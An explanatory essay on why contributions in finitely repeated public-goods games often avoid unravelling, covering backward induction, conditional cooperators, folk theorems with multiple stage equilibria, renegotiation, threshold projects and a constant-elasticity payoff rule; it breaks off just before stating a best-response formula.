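# Why cooperation often survives in public-goods games with a known end when contributions are strategic complements

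## The repeated contribution game and the prediction of zero

A public good, such as clean air or national defence, benefits every member of a group, including those who paid nothing towards it. Each person therefore has a reason to let others pay. Economists study this incentive in the laboratory with the public-goods game. Each player receives some money, decides privately how much to put into a common fund, and takes an equal share of what the fund produces.

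When a group plays a public-goods game for a number of rounds that everyone knows in advance, a standard argument from game theory implies that selfish players will contribute nothing, even in the first round. People in experiments usually contribute a good deal. Groups often keep cooperating until close to the end when contributions are strategic complements, which means, roughly, that one person's contribution gives the others more reason to contribute. The argument for zero is easiest to follow in a simpler game without this complementarity, and most of the evidence also comes from that game.

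### One round

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, gave four players 20 tokens each. (They also ran versions in which players could fine one another; everything here comes from the version without fines.) A token that a player keeps is worth one token to that player. A token in the fund pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, the contributor included. So in any round a player earns

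20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

If all four players give all 20 of their tokens, the fund holds 80 tokens and each player earns 32. If all four give nothing, each earns 20. But a player can earn more by backing out when the others contribute. If three players give 20 and the fourth gives nothing, the fund holds 60 tokens and pays 24 to each player, so the fourth ends with 44, including the 20 they kept. A player who gives all 20 while the others give nothing ends the round with 8, and the others each end with 28.

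| What the other three each give | Earnings from giving 0 | Earnings from giving 10 | Earnings from giving 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| 10 | 32 | 26 | 20 |
| 20 | 44 | 38 | 32 |

Earnings fall by the same amount along every row because a contributed token costs its owner one token and returns 0.4, a loss of 0.6 whatever the others do. A player's best response is the choice that earns the most money given what the others do, and here it is always to contribute zero. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which everyone is playing a best response, so the only equilibrium of this game is for nobody to contribute. Yet the same token earns the group as a whole 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 tokens. The dilemma arises whenever a contributed token returns less than one token to each member but more than one to all members together.

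Economists call this a linear public-goods game, because each token yields the same fixed return no matter how many others are in the fund.

### Ten rounds with a known end

Fehr and Gächter had their players repeat the single round, called the stage game, and announced publicly that there would be exactly ten rounds. Repetition seems to give a selfish player a reason to contribute. The player might contribute in round three in the hope that the others will respond by contributing in round four, and with a return of 0.4 on every token the others put in, a small response would cover the cost.

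Backward induction, which means solving a game of known length by settling the last round first, predicts that selfish players will give nothing in any round. In a ten-round game, nothing follows round ten, so a selfish player treats it as a single game and gives nothing. The only reason to give in round nine would be to influence round ten, but the players already know that round ten will bring zero whatever happens, so they give nothing in round nine either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. Brañas-Garza and Espinosa (2008), in *Unraveling Public Good Games*, state the argument in terms of retaliation. They argue that no one can punish a player for cutting contributions in the last round, and that once everyone sees this, no one can credibly threaten to punish a cut in the round before.

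The outcome is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that remains an equilibrium from every point of the game onward, so every threat in it is credible. Andreoni (1988) notes in *Why Free Ride?* that the equilibrium of the finitely repeated game is unique, with zero contributions in every round.

This argument predicts that players will contribute nothing in any round, including the first, rather than start high and gradually contribute less. The reasoning covers the rounds one at a time, but players complete it before anyone has made a choice. In the worked example, each player therefore earns 200 tokens instead of a possible 320.

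The argument mainly assumes that players care only about their own money, can carry out the reasoning, and know that the others do and can too. It also assumes that everyone knows which round is the last. In the Honduran villages studied in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025), for instance, players did not know how many rounds there would be, so they could not reason back from a final round.

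### Unravelling, decay and the end-game effect

Writers on these games use "unravelling" both for the reasoning just described and for the falls in contributions that experimenters observe. Here it means only the reasoning. Selfish players who carried it out would contribute nothing in every round, so their contributions would never fall.

Decay is a gradual fall in contributions over the rounds, while an end-game effect is a sharp fall in the last round or the last few. A single experiment can show both. Andreoni's players had 50 tokens each, a return of 0.5, and ten announced rounds. In groups of five that stayed together, the average contribution fell from 24.1 tokens in round one to 13.7 in round nine, and then to 5.8 in round ten. The share of players giving nothing rose from 17 per cent in round one to 40 per cent in round nine and 70 per cent in round ten.

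Falling contributions alone are poor evidence that players are reasoning backward from the last round, because contributions also fall when the end is unknown. *Public Goods* (Ledyard 1993), a survey of the early experiments, describes one by Isaac, McCue and Plott in which nobody knew which round would be the last. Contributions paid for 8.8 units of the public good in the first round and only 2.1 by the fifth, although the group would have done best with 23 or 24.

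An end-game effect is better evidence because it shows that at least some players treat the end as special, though that falls far short of following the full argument for contributing zero. Brañas-Garza and Espinosa ran a five-round linear game with 48 students in fixed groups of four. Average contributions, out of 100 coins, were 39, 35 and 31 in the first three rounds and 18 in each of the last two, so the drop came one round before the end. Afterwards the students guessed the session's total contribution in each round and were paid for accuracy. Although they had just played through an end-game effect, slightly more than half gave guesses that showed none.

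Players who have been through the game before predict its ending better, but they may still contribute early on. In *Cooperation over finite horizons*, Ambrus and Pathak (2006) sometimes had a group start a second ten-round game together, and asked its members beforehand what they expected. 69 per cent of them predicted that nobody would give anything in round ten. All of those who predicted this still contributed in round one, giving on average more than half of what they had. They had taken the first step of the backward argument correctly but did not act as if the remaining steps followed.

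### The usual pattern in linear games

The prediction of zero contributions is badly wrong at the start of a repeated game but much more accurate at the end. Ledyard's rule of thumb for a single play of the game is that players contribute 40 to 60 per cent of what would be best for the group. Contributions in the first round of a repeated game are similar. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 experiments in which average first-round contributions were between 40 and 60 per cent of the endowment, the money or tokens that each player starts with. In the final round, 73 per cent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing, and many of the others gave very little.

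How steeply contributions decay depends on the return. Isaac, Walker and Thomas, whose ten-round experiment Ledyard reports in detail, varied it. Across all conditions, contributions fell from 51 per cent of the endowment in the first round to 37 per cent in the last. With a return of 0.3 per token, they fell from 43 to 17 per cent. With a return of 0.75, they hardly changed, going from 60 to 57 per cent, even though giving nothing was still the most profitable choice in every round. To show that complementarity sustains cooperation, one therefore has to rule out the possibility that people kept contributing because it cost them little.

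Ledyard warned that in this field "Nothing is known for sure", because so many details of the design affect the result. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) support this with a much larger experiment in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. They ran 360 versions of the game online with 7,100 people, varying 14 features at once. In their first wave of games, contributions without punishment averaged 73 per cent of the endowment. Some of those games allowed chat, some placed the money in the fund by default so that players had to take it out, some lasted one round and some thirty, and some did not tell players when the game would end. An average over such varied games cannot replace the benchmark of 40 to 60 per cent, but it shows that the benchmark applies to short, anonymous games in which players cannot communicate and start with the money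 in their own hands.

A gradual decline in the group average can also hide large swings in individual contributions. In *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in repeated linear games. They classed 21.4 per cent of the players as "Switchers", who moved back and forth between cooperating and holding back, and whose lapses were often brief.

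### Complements, substitutes and people who reciprocate

Suppose four colleagues are writing a bid for a contract, one chapter each, and the client will judge the document as a whole. An extra evening spent on one chapter is worth a lot if the other three are good and close to nothing if they are bad. The colleagues' efforts are strategic complements because each person gains more from working harder when the others work harder. If the same four share an office kitchen and three of them have already cleaned it, an hour of cleaning by the fourth achieves very little. Effort in the kitchen is a strategic substitute, since the benefit of helping falls as the others do more.

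Contributions in the linear game are neither strategic complements nor strategic substitutes. A player loses 0.6 on each contributed token whether the others give nothing or everything, so the best response is always zero. To make contributions complements, an experimenter has to change the payoff rule. If a token returned 0.4 to its contributor when the others gave nothing, and the return rose above one as they gave more, a purely selfish player would want to contribute only when the others gave enough. Under this kind of rule, called payoff complementarity, the payoffs themselves make an extra contribution more profitable when others contribute more, so a player's best response rises with the others' contributions.

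In some early designs, by contrast, the incentive to withhold grew as others gave, as in the kitchen example. In the experiment by Isaac, McCue and Plott, a dollar contributed by one of the better-paid players returned about 34 cents to that player when the group had bought none of the public good, 25 cents once it had ten units, and 13 cents at 24 units. The best response was still zero throughout because the return never came near a dollar.

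One person's contribution can also raise another's even when the payoff rule doesn't create that link. Many people give more when others give more because they want to reciprocate, do their fair share, or avoid being the only one who contributes. This is behavioural complementarity, and people who show it are conditional cooperators. *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments* (Chaudhuri, 2010) describes them as people whose contributions rise with what they believe the group gives on average.

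Identifying such people takes some care, because in an ordinary game two players may give different amounts merely because they expect different contributions from their partners. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, dealt with this by asking each of 140 students to fill in a table showing what they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens. A random draw picked one member of each group whose table counted for real money, so a careless answer could lose them money. The payoffs were those of the worked example, in which a selfish player should write zero for all 21 entries. Only 23 per cent did, while 55 per cent were conditional cooperators. Another 12 per cent gave more as the others gave more up to a point and then gave less, and 10 per cent fitted no category. Hausladen and colleagues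 cite a meta-analysis of studies using this method that found 61.3 per cent conditional cooperators and 19.2 per cent free riders.

Conditional cooperators differ widely in generosity. In *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2020) estimate that about one-quarter of people roughly match the others' average contribution, so many conditional cooperators match it only partly. Partial matching is enough to make contributions decline. If everyone gives 80 per cent of what the others gave in the previous round, a group that starts at 10 tokens each gives 8 in the second round, 6.4 in the third, and about 1.3 in the tenth. Real contributions fall more slowly because players only partly adjust their expectations to what they last saw. But Fischbacher and Gächter also concluded from their simulations that contributions decline even without free riders, as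 long as people match each other imperfectly.

Behavioural complementarity, the habit of following others, can keep contributions in a linear game well above zero for a while, but it then helps to bring them down, and nothing in the payoffs counteracts the decline. Payoff complementarity might counteract it, but an experiment on such a game has to separate the cooperation due to the payoff rule from the reciprocity that players would have shown anyway.

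### Fixed groups and regrouping

How players are grouped also affects what a known end can mean. The experimenter can keep the same players together for all the rounds (fixed groups) or mix them with new partners each round (regrouping). Fehr and Gächter did both. Some of their players kept the same three partners for ten rounds, while others sat in a room of 24 people whom a computer divided into new groups of four each round.

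A selfish player in a fixed group may have a reason to look cooperative. If giving 10 tokens in round three persuades the others to keep giving for several more rounds, the player may gain more than the 6 tokens it costs. A regrouped player who does the same loses 6 tokens to impress people who will probably be in other groups next time, so Andreoni describes every round as an end-game for such a player. Fischbacher and Gächter, who also regrouped their players, calculated a 72 per cent chance that a player would meet a given person from round one again. But play was anonymous, so nobody could recognise or reward an old partner. That removes most of the reason to build a reputation, though a generous act could still in principle lead others to give and eventually benefit the player who started it.

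Regrouped play therefore helps test explanations for cooperation. A selfish player in a regrouped session hardly needs backward induction, because each round is close to a single game, where the best choice is to contribute zero. Andreoni's regrouped players nevertheless began by contributing an average of 25.4 of their 50 tokens. Neither reputation nor a failure to reason back from round ten can explain these contributions, but confusion about the rules or a taste for cooperating might.

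If reputation mattered much in linear games, fixed groups should give more than regrouped players until near the end. Andreoni found the reverse in all ten rounds. In round ten, regrouped players still gave 12.2 tokens, while players in fixed groups were down to 5.8. Fehr and Gächter found the expected pattern. Players in fixed groups averaged 7.5 out of 20 tokens over the ten rounds and 3.2 in the last, while regrouped players averaged 3.7 and 1.9. Many of these players had just played a version with fines, which may have affected both groups' figures. *Partners versus Strangers* (Andreoni and Croson 2008) collected 13 such comparisons. Fixed groups gave more in five, regrouped players gave more in four, and the other four showed no difference. The experiments differ too much for this count to settle much, but a strong and general reputation effect should have led fixed groups to give more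 in more of them.

The difference between fixed and regrouped players was clearer when Andreoni unexpectedly told some of them after round ten that they would play another ten rounds. Contributions in fixed groups immediately returned to within 0.2 tokens of their round-one level. Those of regrouped players rose from 9.9 tokens to 14.5, then fell to 5.3 two rounds later. Only 15 people in fixed groups played after the restart, but Croson repeated it in a separate experiment and also found a larger jump in fixed groups. If contributions decayed only because players slowly learned that giving nothing pays best, announcing more rounds should not have raised them.

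## When backward induction rules out contributions and when it does not

The argument for zero contributions has several steps, and each relies on an assumption. The steps for the ten-round linear game are as follows.

| Step | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|
| Nothing follows round ten. | Everyone knows that round ten is the last. |
| In round ten every player gives nothing. | Players care only about their own money, and a single round has one Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gives. |
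| Nothing that happens in round nine can change round ten. | Each round is a fresh start, so earlier contributions do not alter later payoffs. |
| In round nine, too, every player gives nothing. | Each player knows that the others are selfish and know when the game ends. |
| The same holds for round eight, and so on back to round one. | Each player knows that the others know this, that they know the others know it, and so on. |

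A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In round ten, the last round, a selfish player gives nothing whatever the others are like, so the player doesn't need to know anything about them. To rule out contributing in round nine, the player has to know that the others are selfish, since otherwise a contribution might lead them to contribute in round ten. In round eight, the player also has to know that the others know this about one another. Each earlier round adds another layer of knowledge, so the player needs nine layers by round one.

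The end must also be common knowledge among the players. In Salmi (2024), each partner privately knows a deadline by which the relationship must end. The partners can keep cooperating even when their deadlines are so closely correlated that the ending time is almost common knowledge. This is a good reason for experimenters to announce the number of rounds aloud, as Fehr and Gächter did, so that each player sees that the others hear it too.

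Common knowledge of selfishness is at least as fragile, because a small suspicion that a partner is a genuine cooperator can give a selfish player reason to cooperate for much of a long game. If players really are unselfish, backward induction fails in round ten itself, because someone who would rather match the others than keep the money wants to give 20 tokens when each of them does. If all four members of a group had this preference, and knew that they all did, giving 20 each would be an equilibrium of the single round, though it would not be one if they cared only about their earnings. Behavioural complementarity can block backward induction in this way, but only in a group that happens to include people with such preferences.

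The argument also assumes that players decide what to do in each round separately. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) analyzes a case in which they do not, using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this two-player game, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player adopts the rule "cooperate until someone defects, then defect for good" and chooses only the probability of following it, which is the same at every point of the game. A slightly unreliable player is therefore about as likely to slip in the first round as in the last. A slip triggers defection in all later rounds, which on average make up half of the other rounds.

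Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 5 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, and a lone defector gets 8. A player who defects gains 3 at once and loses 3 in every later round. Full cooperation is an equilibrium in the paper's sense if (number of rounds − 1) × 3 is at least 2 × 3, so three rounds are enough. The same reasoning extends to finite public-goods games. But the result holds only if nobody can plan to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which is the plan that starts the unravelling. The result may well describe people who follow a habit, but a selfish player who can count the rounds does better by defecting in the last one.

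### Complements with only one equilibrium

Backward induction still works under payoff complementarity as long as a single round has only one equilibrium. Suppose the return on a player's token in the linear game rises with what the others give, from 0.4 when they give nothing to 0.9 when they give everything. The player's loss from contributing a token then shrinks from 0.6 to 0.1 but never disappears, so a selfish player gives nothing in round ten, and the same reasoning as before rules out contributions in the other nine rounds.

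Backward induction can rule out contributions even when a selfish player would sometimes want to give. Suppose the payoff rule makes it most profitable to give exactly half of what the others give on average. Contributions are then strategic complements, since the best response is 10 tokens if the others give 20 each and 5 if they give 10. But a group of selfish players cannot settle at 20, because each would rather give 10, or at 10, because each would rather give 5. Zero is the only level at which no one wants to change their contribution. Selfish players therefore give nothing in the last round, whatever happened earlier, and by backward induction they give nothing in the earlier rounds either.

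The equilibrium contribution need not be zero. If the most profitable contribution is 4 tokens plus half of the others' average, the only equilibrium is 8 tokens each, because 4 plus half of 8 is 8. Selfish players would give 8 tokens in every round, with no decay and no end-game effect. Self-interest can therefore explain contributions of 8 tokens through the last round, and only contributions above 8 would need another explanation.

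A second equilibrium requires a steeper response. Somewhere in the range of contributions, a player must want to add at least one token when each of the others adds one. Whether this happens depends on how strong the complementarity is, which experimenters can adjust in some production formulas.

### More than one equilibrium

A small invented game shows what changes. Two people each choose to contribute None, Middle or High, and each earns the following.

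| The other player chooses | Earnings from None | Earnings from Middle | Earnings from High |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Middle | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| High | 3 | 5 | 4 |

A player who moves up from None to Middle loses 1 if the other player chooses None, gains 1 if the other chooses Middle, and gains 2 if the other chooses High, so this step has payoff complementarity. Moving from Middle to High lowers the player's payoff by 1 whatever the other chooses, like contributing a token in the linear game.

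The best response to None is None, which pays 1. The best response to Middle is Middle, which pays 3, and the best response to High is also Middle, which pays 5. So the single round has two equilibria in which players do not randomise, one where both choose None and one where both choose Middle. Both choosing High would earn each player 4, more than in either equilibrium, but either player could then earn 5 by switching to Middle.

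Suppose at first that High is not available, so that Middle counts as a full contribution. Two selfish players who expect Middle from each other in the last round will both choose it, because switching to None would cut a player's earnings from 3 to 2. The same holds in every earlier round, because playing an equilibrium of the stage game in every round, regardless of what has happened, is always subgame-perfect. Nobody can gain by deviating within a round, and no deviation affects later play. Full contribution in every round is therefore as consistent with backward induction as zero contribution is in the linear game, and it does not require players to be kind, confused or worried about their reputation.

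Choosing None in every round is also subgame-perfect, as is any pattern that switches between the two equilibria on a schedule both players expect, so the theory no longer makes a single prediction. A selfish player's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do. If the other chooses Middle with probability *p* and None otherwise, Middle earns 3*p* on average and None earns 1 + *p*, so Middle is better only if *p* is above one half. Two players who each expect the other to choose None can therefore stay at None for all ten rounds, and their expectations will be correct each time.

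When High is available again, players can reach it in the first round of a two-round game. They both choose High in round one, then both choose Middle in round two if nobody cheated and None if somebody did. The most profitable way to cheat is to choose Middle against High, which brings 5 instead of 4 in round one but only 1 instead of 3 in round two. A player who cheats therefore earns 6 in total, while one who keeps to the plan earns 7. The threat is credible because None is itself an equilibrium, so a player who expects the other to choose None earns the most by choosing None too.

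High is not an equilibrium of the one-round game, so selfish players who choose it in round one contribute more than they would if there were only one round. They can sustain this because the last round has more than one equilibrium, and they can make playing the better one depend on earlier contributions. In the linear game, selfish players contribute zero in the last round whatever happened earlier, so they have no better outcome to withhold.

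Extending the game to ten rounds makes the plan more stable. The players choose High nine times and Middle once, earning 39 each, against 30 for Middle throughout and 10 for None throughout. A player who cheats in round nine still gains 1 and loses 2, and one who cheats earlier also forfeits some rounds of High. Contributions fall from High to Middle in round ten. An experimenter who saw that drop might conclude that the players had only just worked out the logic of the last round, when in fact they had followed it correctly from the beginning.

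Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved the general result. Under weak conditions, a subgame-perfect equilibrium of a long enough game can bring average earnings close to any combination that is feasible and individually rational. A combination is feasible if some mixture of choices produces it, and individually rational if each player gets at least as much as they could secure if the others tried to minimize their earnings. For public goods, the most important condition is that every player has two single-round equilibria that pay them different amounts, as None and Middle do here. Average earnings may only come close to the target because play in the final round must be a single-round equilibrium. In the example, the average is 3.9 over ten rounds and would be 3.99 over a hundred, but it never reaches 4.

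Results of this kind are called folk theorems. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, identified exactly when this one holds. Demeze-Jouatsa (2018), in *A note on "Necessary and sufficient conditions for the perfect finite horizon folk theorem"*, found that the strategies in Smith's proof were not subgame-perfect, but confirmed the result with another proof. For games with a single stage equilibrium, *Refundable Deposits* (2026) proposes changing the game by adding refundable deposits. A sufficiently long finite game can then support any outcome that players of an endless game could sustain by threatening to return permanently to a stage equilibrium.

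A folk theorem describes which outcomes are possible. In the three-action game, these include both averages close to 4 and choosing None in every round. So the theorem can explain why contributions in a game of strong complements need not unravel, but it doesn't predict whether they will stay high, or in which groups.

### Renegotiating the punishment

The plan that supports High relies on a punishment that both players would want to abandon. If one player cheats in round one, the plan calls for None, which gives each of them 1, although Middle is also an equilibrium and would give each of them 3. The victim could propose Middle so that neither player loses 2, and the cheat would be unlikely to object. But if both players foresee this, the threat of None no longer deters cheating, and the plan fails in round one.

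Renegotiation leads to its own backward induction. If players always agree to play the best equilibrium still available, they will choose Middle in round two whatever happens in round one. Round one then cannot affect round two, so they choose a stage equilibrium in round one as well, and the best one is Middle. The same holds for ten rounds. Renegotiation therefore rules out High, but players still choose Middle rather than None. Where full contribution is already a stage equilibrium, renegotiation does not rule it out.

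This objection applies more strongly to games of complements than to most others. If everyone also benefits from what others give, all players prefer the highest equilibrium to any lower one. For example, a player earns 3 when both choose Middle, 2 from choosing None against Middle, and 1 when both choose None. Moving to a worse equilibrium after someone cheats therefore hurts the victim as well as the cheat. In other games, the players may prefer different equilibria, and the victim can then insist on ending with the one that suits them.

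Benoit and Krishna (1993) showed in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* that as the game grows longer, the set of average earnings possible in equilibria that withstand renegotiation shrinks to a single point or to a connected part of the Pareto frontier, the outcomes from which nobody can gain without someone else losing. In the three-action game, it shrinks to a single point, at 3 per round for each player.

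The strength of the objection depends on whether players can talk and whether they would believe each other. In many public-goods experiments, they cannot talk. Forgiveness also requires trust from someone who has just been cheated. Middle is the better choice only for a player who thinks the other is more likely than not to choose it, and a broken agreement makes that harder to believe. A pair might end up at None because they no longer trust each other, even if neither intends to punish the other. Laboratory tests of these threats also support the claim that some people will punish even when it costs them money.

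### Laboratory tests of the threat

Angelova, Bruttel and colleagues (2013), in *Can subgame perfect equilibrium threats foster cooperation?*, tested the folk theorem directly. They added a second equilibrium to the stage game of a prisoner's dilemma, which allowed selfish players to cooperate in every round but the last. In one version this equilibrium was strict, meaning that a player who departed from it alone would lose money. In the other it was weak, so a player could depart from it alone without losing anything. They ran each version over a long and a short horizon and compared these four main conditions with ordinary prisoner's dilemmas of finite length.

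The strict equilibrium raised cooperation rates and the weak one did not, regardless of the horizon. *Voluntary Cooperation Based on Equilibrium Retribution* (2009), an earlier version of the study, calls this quite surprising, and also reports more cooperation over the longer horizon. The surprise is reasonable because, in theory, either equilibrium can support the same cooperation. A plausible explanation is that a threat is less effective when the person making it has nothing to gain by carrying it out. If so, a second equilibrium in a public-goods game would help much only if anyone who deviated from it faced a real loss.

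The experiment does not show whether the strict equilibrium worked for the reason given in the theorem. *On the credibility of punishment in finitely repeated social-dilemma games* (Bayer, 2019) added a condition that helps to answer this. Its 118 students played five six-round games, each with a new partner. One group played an ordinary prisoner's dilemma in which each player earned 5 if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. The other two groups had a third action, punishment, which cost the punisher and hurt the partner. If both punished, each lost 5 in one group and 1 in the other.

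That difference changes the theoretical prediction. Against someone who punishes, a player loses 4 whether they cooperate or defect. If each player loses 5 from mutual punishment, they do better not to punish back, so mutual punishment is not an equilibrium, and backward induction rules out cooperation as it does in the ordinary game. If each loses only 1, mutual punishment is an equilibrium, and selfish players can use it to support cooperation in the first five rounds.

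Whether mutual punishment was an equilibrium made no difference to cooperation in practice. Out of 12 possible cooperative choices per game, pairs averaged 4.15 in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, 5.53 when mutual punishment was an equilibrium, and 5.75 when it was not. Players also punished in the last round, when punishment could no longer deter anyone. Punishments made up 23.7 per cent of last-round choices in the equilibrium version and 16.7 per cent in the other, where a selfish player never has reason to punish. Bayer concludes that much of the punishment came from motives such as resentment at unfair treatment, and that these motives made the threat believable.

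Bayer's equilibrium threat was marginal in round five. A player who defected then gained 3 but lost 3 when the last round switched from mutual defection to mutual punishment, so a selfish player would have been indifferent. A player who defected in round four would have lost 9 in later rounds, so the threat should have worked well up to that point. Cooperation fell from round to round in all three versions, from 59 per cent to 11 per cent in the ordinary game, whereas players following the theoretical plan would have held steady until round five.

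The two experiments give the folk theorem modest support. Adding a strict equilibrium to the prisoner's dilemma helps cooperation, but in Bayer's data a punishment that was not an equilibrium helped as much. Both experiments also concern pairs in a prisoner's dilemma with an extra action, where the second equilibrium is a way for players to hurt each other. They provide little evidence about games in which the better equilibrium is to contribute, because contributing in the last round of those games requires no threat.

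### Projects that a group pays for in instalments

The backward argument also assumes that contributions don't carry over between rounds, but in a building fund, last month's donations are still there this month. Marx and Matthews (2000), in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project*, showed that this accumulation can sustain contributions until a known end, even when nobody would give in a single round. If the contribution period is long and the players are patient and have similar preferences, there are equilibria in which they essentially complete the project. However, completion must bring a jump in benefits beyond what the final contribution would otherwise have added, as when the last few bricks make a homeless shelter usable.

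Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007), in *Giving Little by Little*, tested a simplified version of this theory in an experiment. Three players have six chips each. A player earns 10 cents for each chip they keep. Each of the first 12 chips in the group's fund earns every player 5 cents. The twelfth chip also completes the project, which earns every player a 10-cent bonus and brings their total from the fund to 70 cents each. Further chips add nothing.

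In a single round, selfish players give nothing. Each chip a player contributes costs them a net 5 cents, so they would give at most two chips to get a 10-cent bonus. Three players giving two chips each would contribute only 6 of the 12 chips the project needs.

With four rounds, the players can finish the project. Each player gives one chip per round as long as the total is on schedule, and stops for good if it falls behind. If one player stops early, the others stop in the next round.

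| The player stops giving in | Chips in the fund at the end | Chips the player keeps | The player's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 2 | 6 | 70 cents |
| Round two | 5 | 5 | 75 cents |
| Round three | 8 | 4 | 80 cents |
| Round four | 11 | 3 | 85 cents |
| Never | 12 | 2 | 90 cents |

When the last round begins, the fund holds nine chips and the other two players are about to add one each. The third player's chip costs 10 cents and returns 15, the usual 5 plus the bonus, so a selfish player contributes it without any threat or promise about the future. The prospect of this profit can sustain contributions in earlier rounds, because a player who holds back in round three discourages the others from contributing and loses the chance to earn it.

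The chips are complements near the threshold because the last one is worth giving only if others have supplied the rest. Without the bonus, the final chip costs 10 cents and returns 5, so nobody gives it, and backward induction rules out the earlier contributions too. Duffy and colleagues calculated that any bonus between 5 and 20 cents would allow completion over four rounds but not in one, so the result does not depend on their choice of exactly 10 cents. Even with the bonus, there is still an equilibrium in which nobody gives.

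The economist Thomas Schelling had suggested a simpler reason for paying in instalments. Two parties who distrust each other can each risk a small sum and see what the other does before risking more. If he was right, spreading contributions over several rounds should help whether or not there is a bonus. Duffy and colleagues therefore ran the game over one round and over four, each with and without a bonus. The 240 participants played 15 games each and changed partners after every game, which gave 300 groups in each condition.

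| Condition | Average chips per group | Groups that completed the project, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| One round, with bonus | 3.02 | 0 |
| Four rounds, with bonus | 6.51 | 38 |
| One round, no bonus | 2.65 | 1 |
| Four rounds, no bonus | 5.16 | 18 |

Instalments roughly doubled contributions, as both theories predict when there is a bonus. But they raised contributions nearly as much without one, when, by Marx and Matthews's argument, selfish players have no reason to give in any round. Moving from one round to four added 3.5 chips with the bonus and 2.5 without, a difference that Duffy and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. With only four sessions in each condition, they could easily have missed a real difference of one chip.

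Over four rounds, groups with a bonus gave somewhat more on average and completed the project about twice as often as groups without one. But the effect was weak where the theory predicts it. When a group entered the last round with between 6 and 11 chips in the fund, players gave an average of 0.38 chips with the bonus and 0.30 without, which was again not a reliable difference. If players had been contributing in order to reach the profitable final step, they should have taken it here. Duffy and colleagues point out that the completion plan is hard to follow, because players have to reason back over several rounds and trust two strangers to have the same plan in mind.

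The evidence also raised difficulties for Schelling's explanation. Duffy and colleagues recruited another 60 people for a four-round game without a bonus, in which players learned what the group had given only at the end, so nobody could test the others' good faith with a small first step. Groups still averaged 4.15 chips, clearly more than the 2.65 of the one-round game. Groups with feedback averaged 5.16, but the difference was at best marginally significant. Without a bonus, players who could see the fund gave something 34 per cent of the time when the others had given in the previous round, and 9 per cent of the time when they had not. This response explains only part of the rise in total giving.

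One possibility is that people contributed by mistake, since four rounds gave them four chances to do so. Nobody can give less than zero, so if most people intend to give nothing, their mistakes can only raise the total. Some apparent mistakes may also have been deliberate attempts to get others to contribute.

These results are consistent with Marx and Matthews, who showed that completing the project is one of several equilibria but did not claim that groups would reach it. Of the 300 groups that had four rounds and a bonus, 262 gave fewer than 12 chips and so did not complete the project. The 300 groups averaged 8.43 chips in the first five games of a session and 4.97 in the last five, so with experience players moved away from the equilibrium in which the project is completed and towards the one in which nobody gives.

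## What happens as contributions become stronger complements

Complementarity creates a second equilibrium only when it is strong enough, so behaviour should change as an experimenter raises it step by step. Fenig, Gallipoli and Halevy (2018) report such an experiment in *Piercing the 'Payoff Function' Veil*. They began with the linear game of the worked example, with four players, 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4, and created four new versions by changing how the fund combines contributions. Giving nothing is still the only equilibrium in two of these versions, while the other two add an equilibrium in which everyone gives everything.

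### The payoff rule

In each round a player earns

20 − own contribution + β × (g₁^ρ + g₂^ρ + g₃^ρ + g₄^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where g₁ to g₄ are the four contributions and β is 0.4. The exponent ρ (the Greek letter rho) sets the strength of the complementarity. When ρ is 1, the bracket is the plain sum of the contributions and the game is linear. Contributions become stronger complements as ρ falls, so a lower number means more complementarity. Economists call this a constant-elasticity function, because the ease with which one player's tokens can replace another's depends only on ρ and not on the amounts.

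With ρ below 1, the fund pays more for the same total when contributions are equal. If a group gives 40 tokens in the linear game, each member receives 16 from the fund, regardless of who gave them. With ρ at 0.54, each member receives 52 if all four gave 10, but only 29 if two gave 20 and the other two gave nothing.

The formula gives the following earnings for two of the versions.

| What the other three each give | ρ = 0.65, giving 0 | ρ = 0.65, giving 10 | ρ = 0.65, giving 20 | ρ = 0.54, giving 0 | ρ = 0.54, giving 10 | ρ = 0.54, giving 20 |
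|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 20.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 41.4 | 50.6 | 62.1 | 63.6 |
| 20 | 63.4 | 68.3 | 67.5 | 81.2 | 99.7 | 104.2 |

The top row matches the linear game, because a lone contributor gets back 0.4 per token whatever ρ is. In the bottom row, where the others give everything, a selfish player does best by holding back about half at ρ = 0.65 and by giving everything at ρ = 0.54.

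### The best response

Write Y for the whole expression (g₁^ρ + g₂^ρ + g₃^ρ + g₄^ρ)^(1/ρ) and g for the player's own contribution. Differentiating the payoff shows that one more token returns

β × (Y ÷ g)^(1 − ρ)

to the player who gives it. The return is very high when the player has given little and the others a lot, and it falls as the player gives more. A selfish player keeps adding tokens until the return drops to 1, the value of a token kept.

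At that point (Y ÷ g)^(1 − ρ) equals 1 ÷ β. Raising both sides to the power ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) turns the left side into Y^ρ ÷ g^ρ, and Y^ρ is the sum of the player's own g^ρ and the same term for each of the others. With *n* players, this gives

1 + (n − 1) × (M ÷ g)^ρ = β^(−ρ/(1 − ρ)),

where M is the generalised mean of the others' contributions. To find it, raise each of their contributions to the power ρ, take the average, and raise the result to the power 1/ρ. Solving for g gives the best response:

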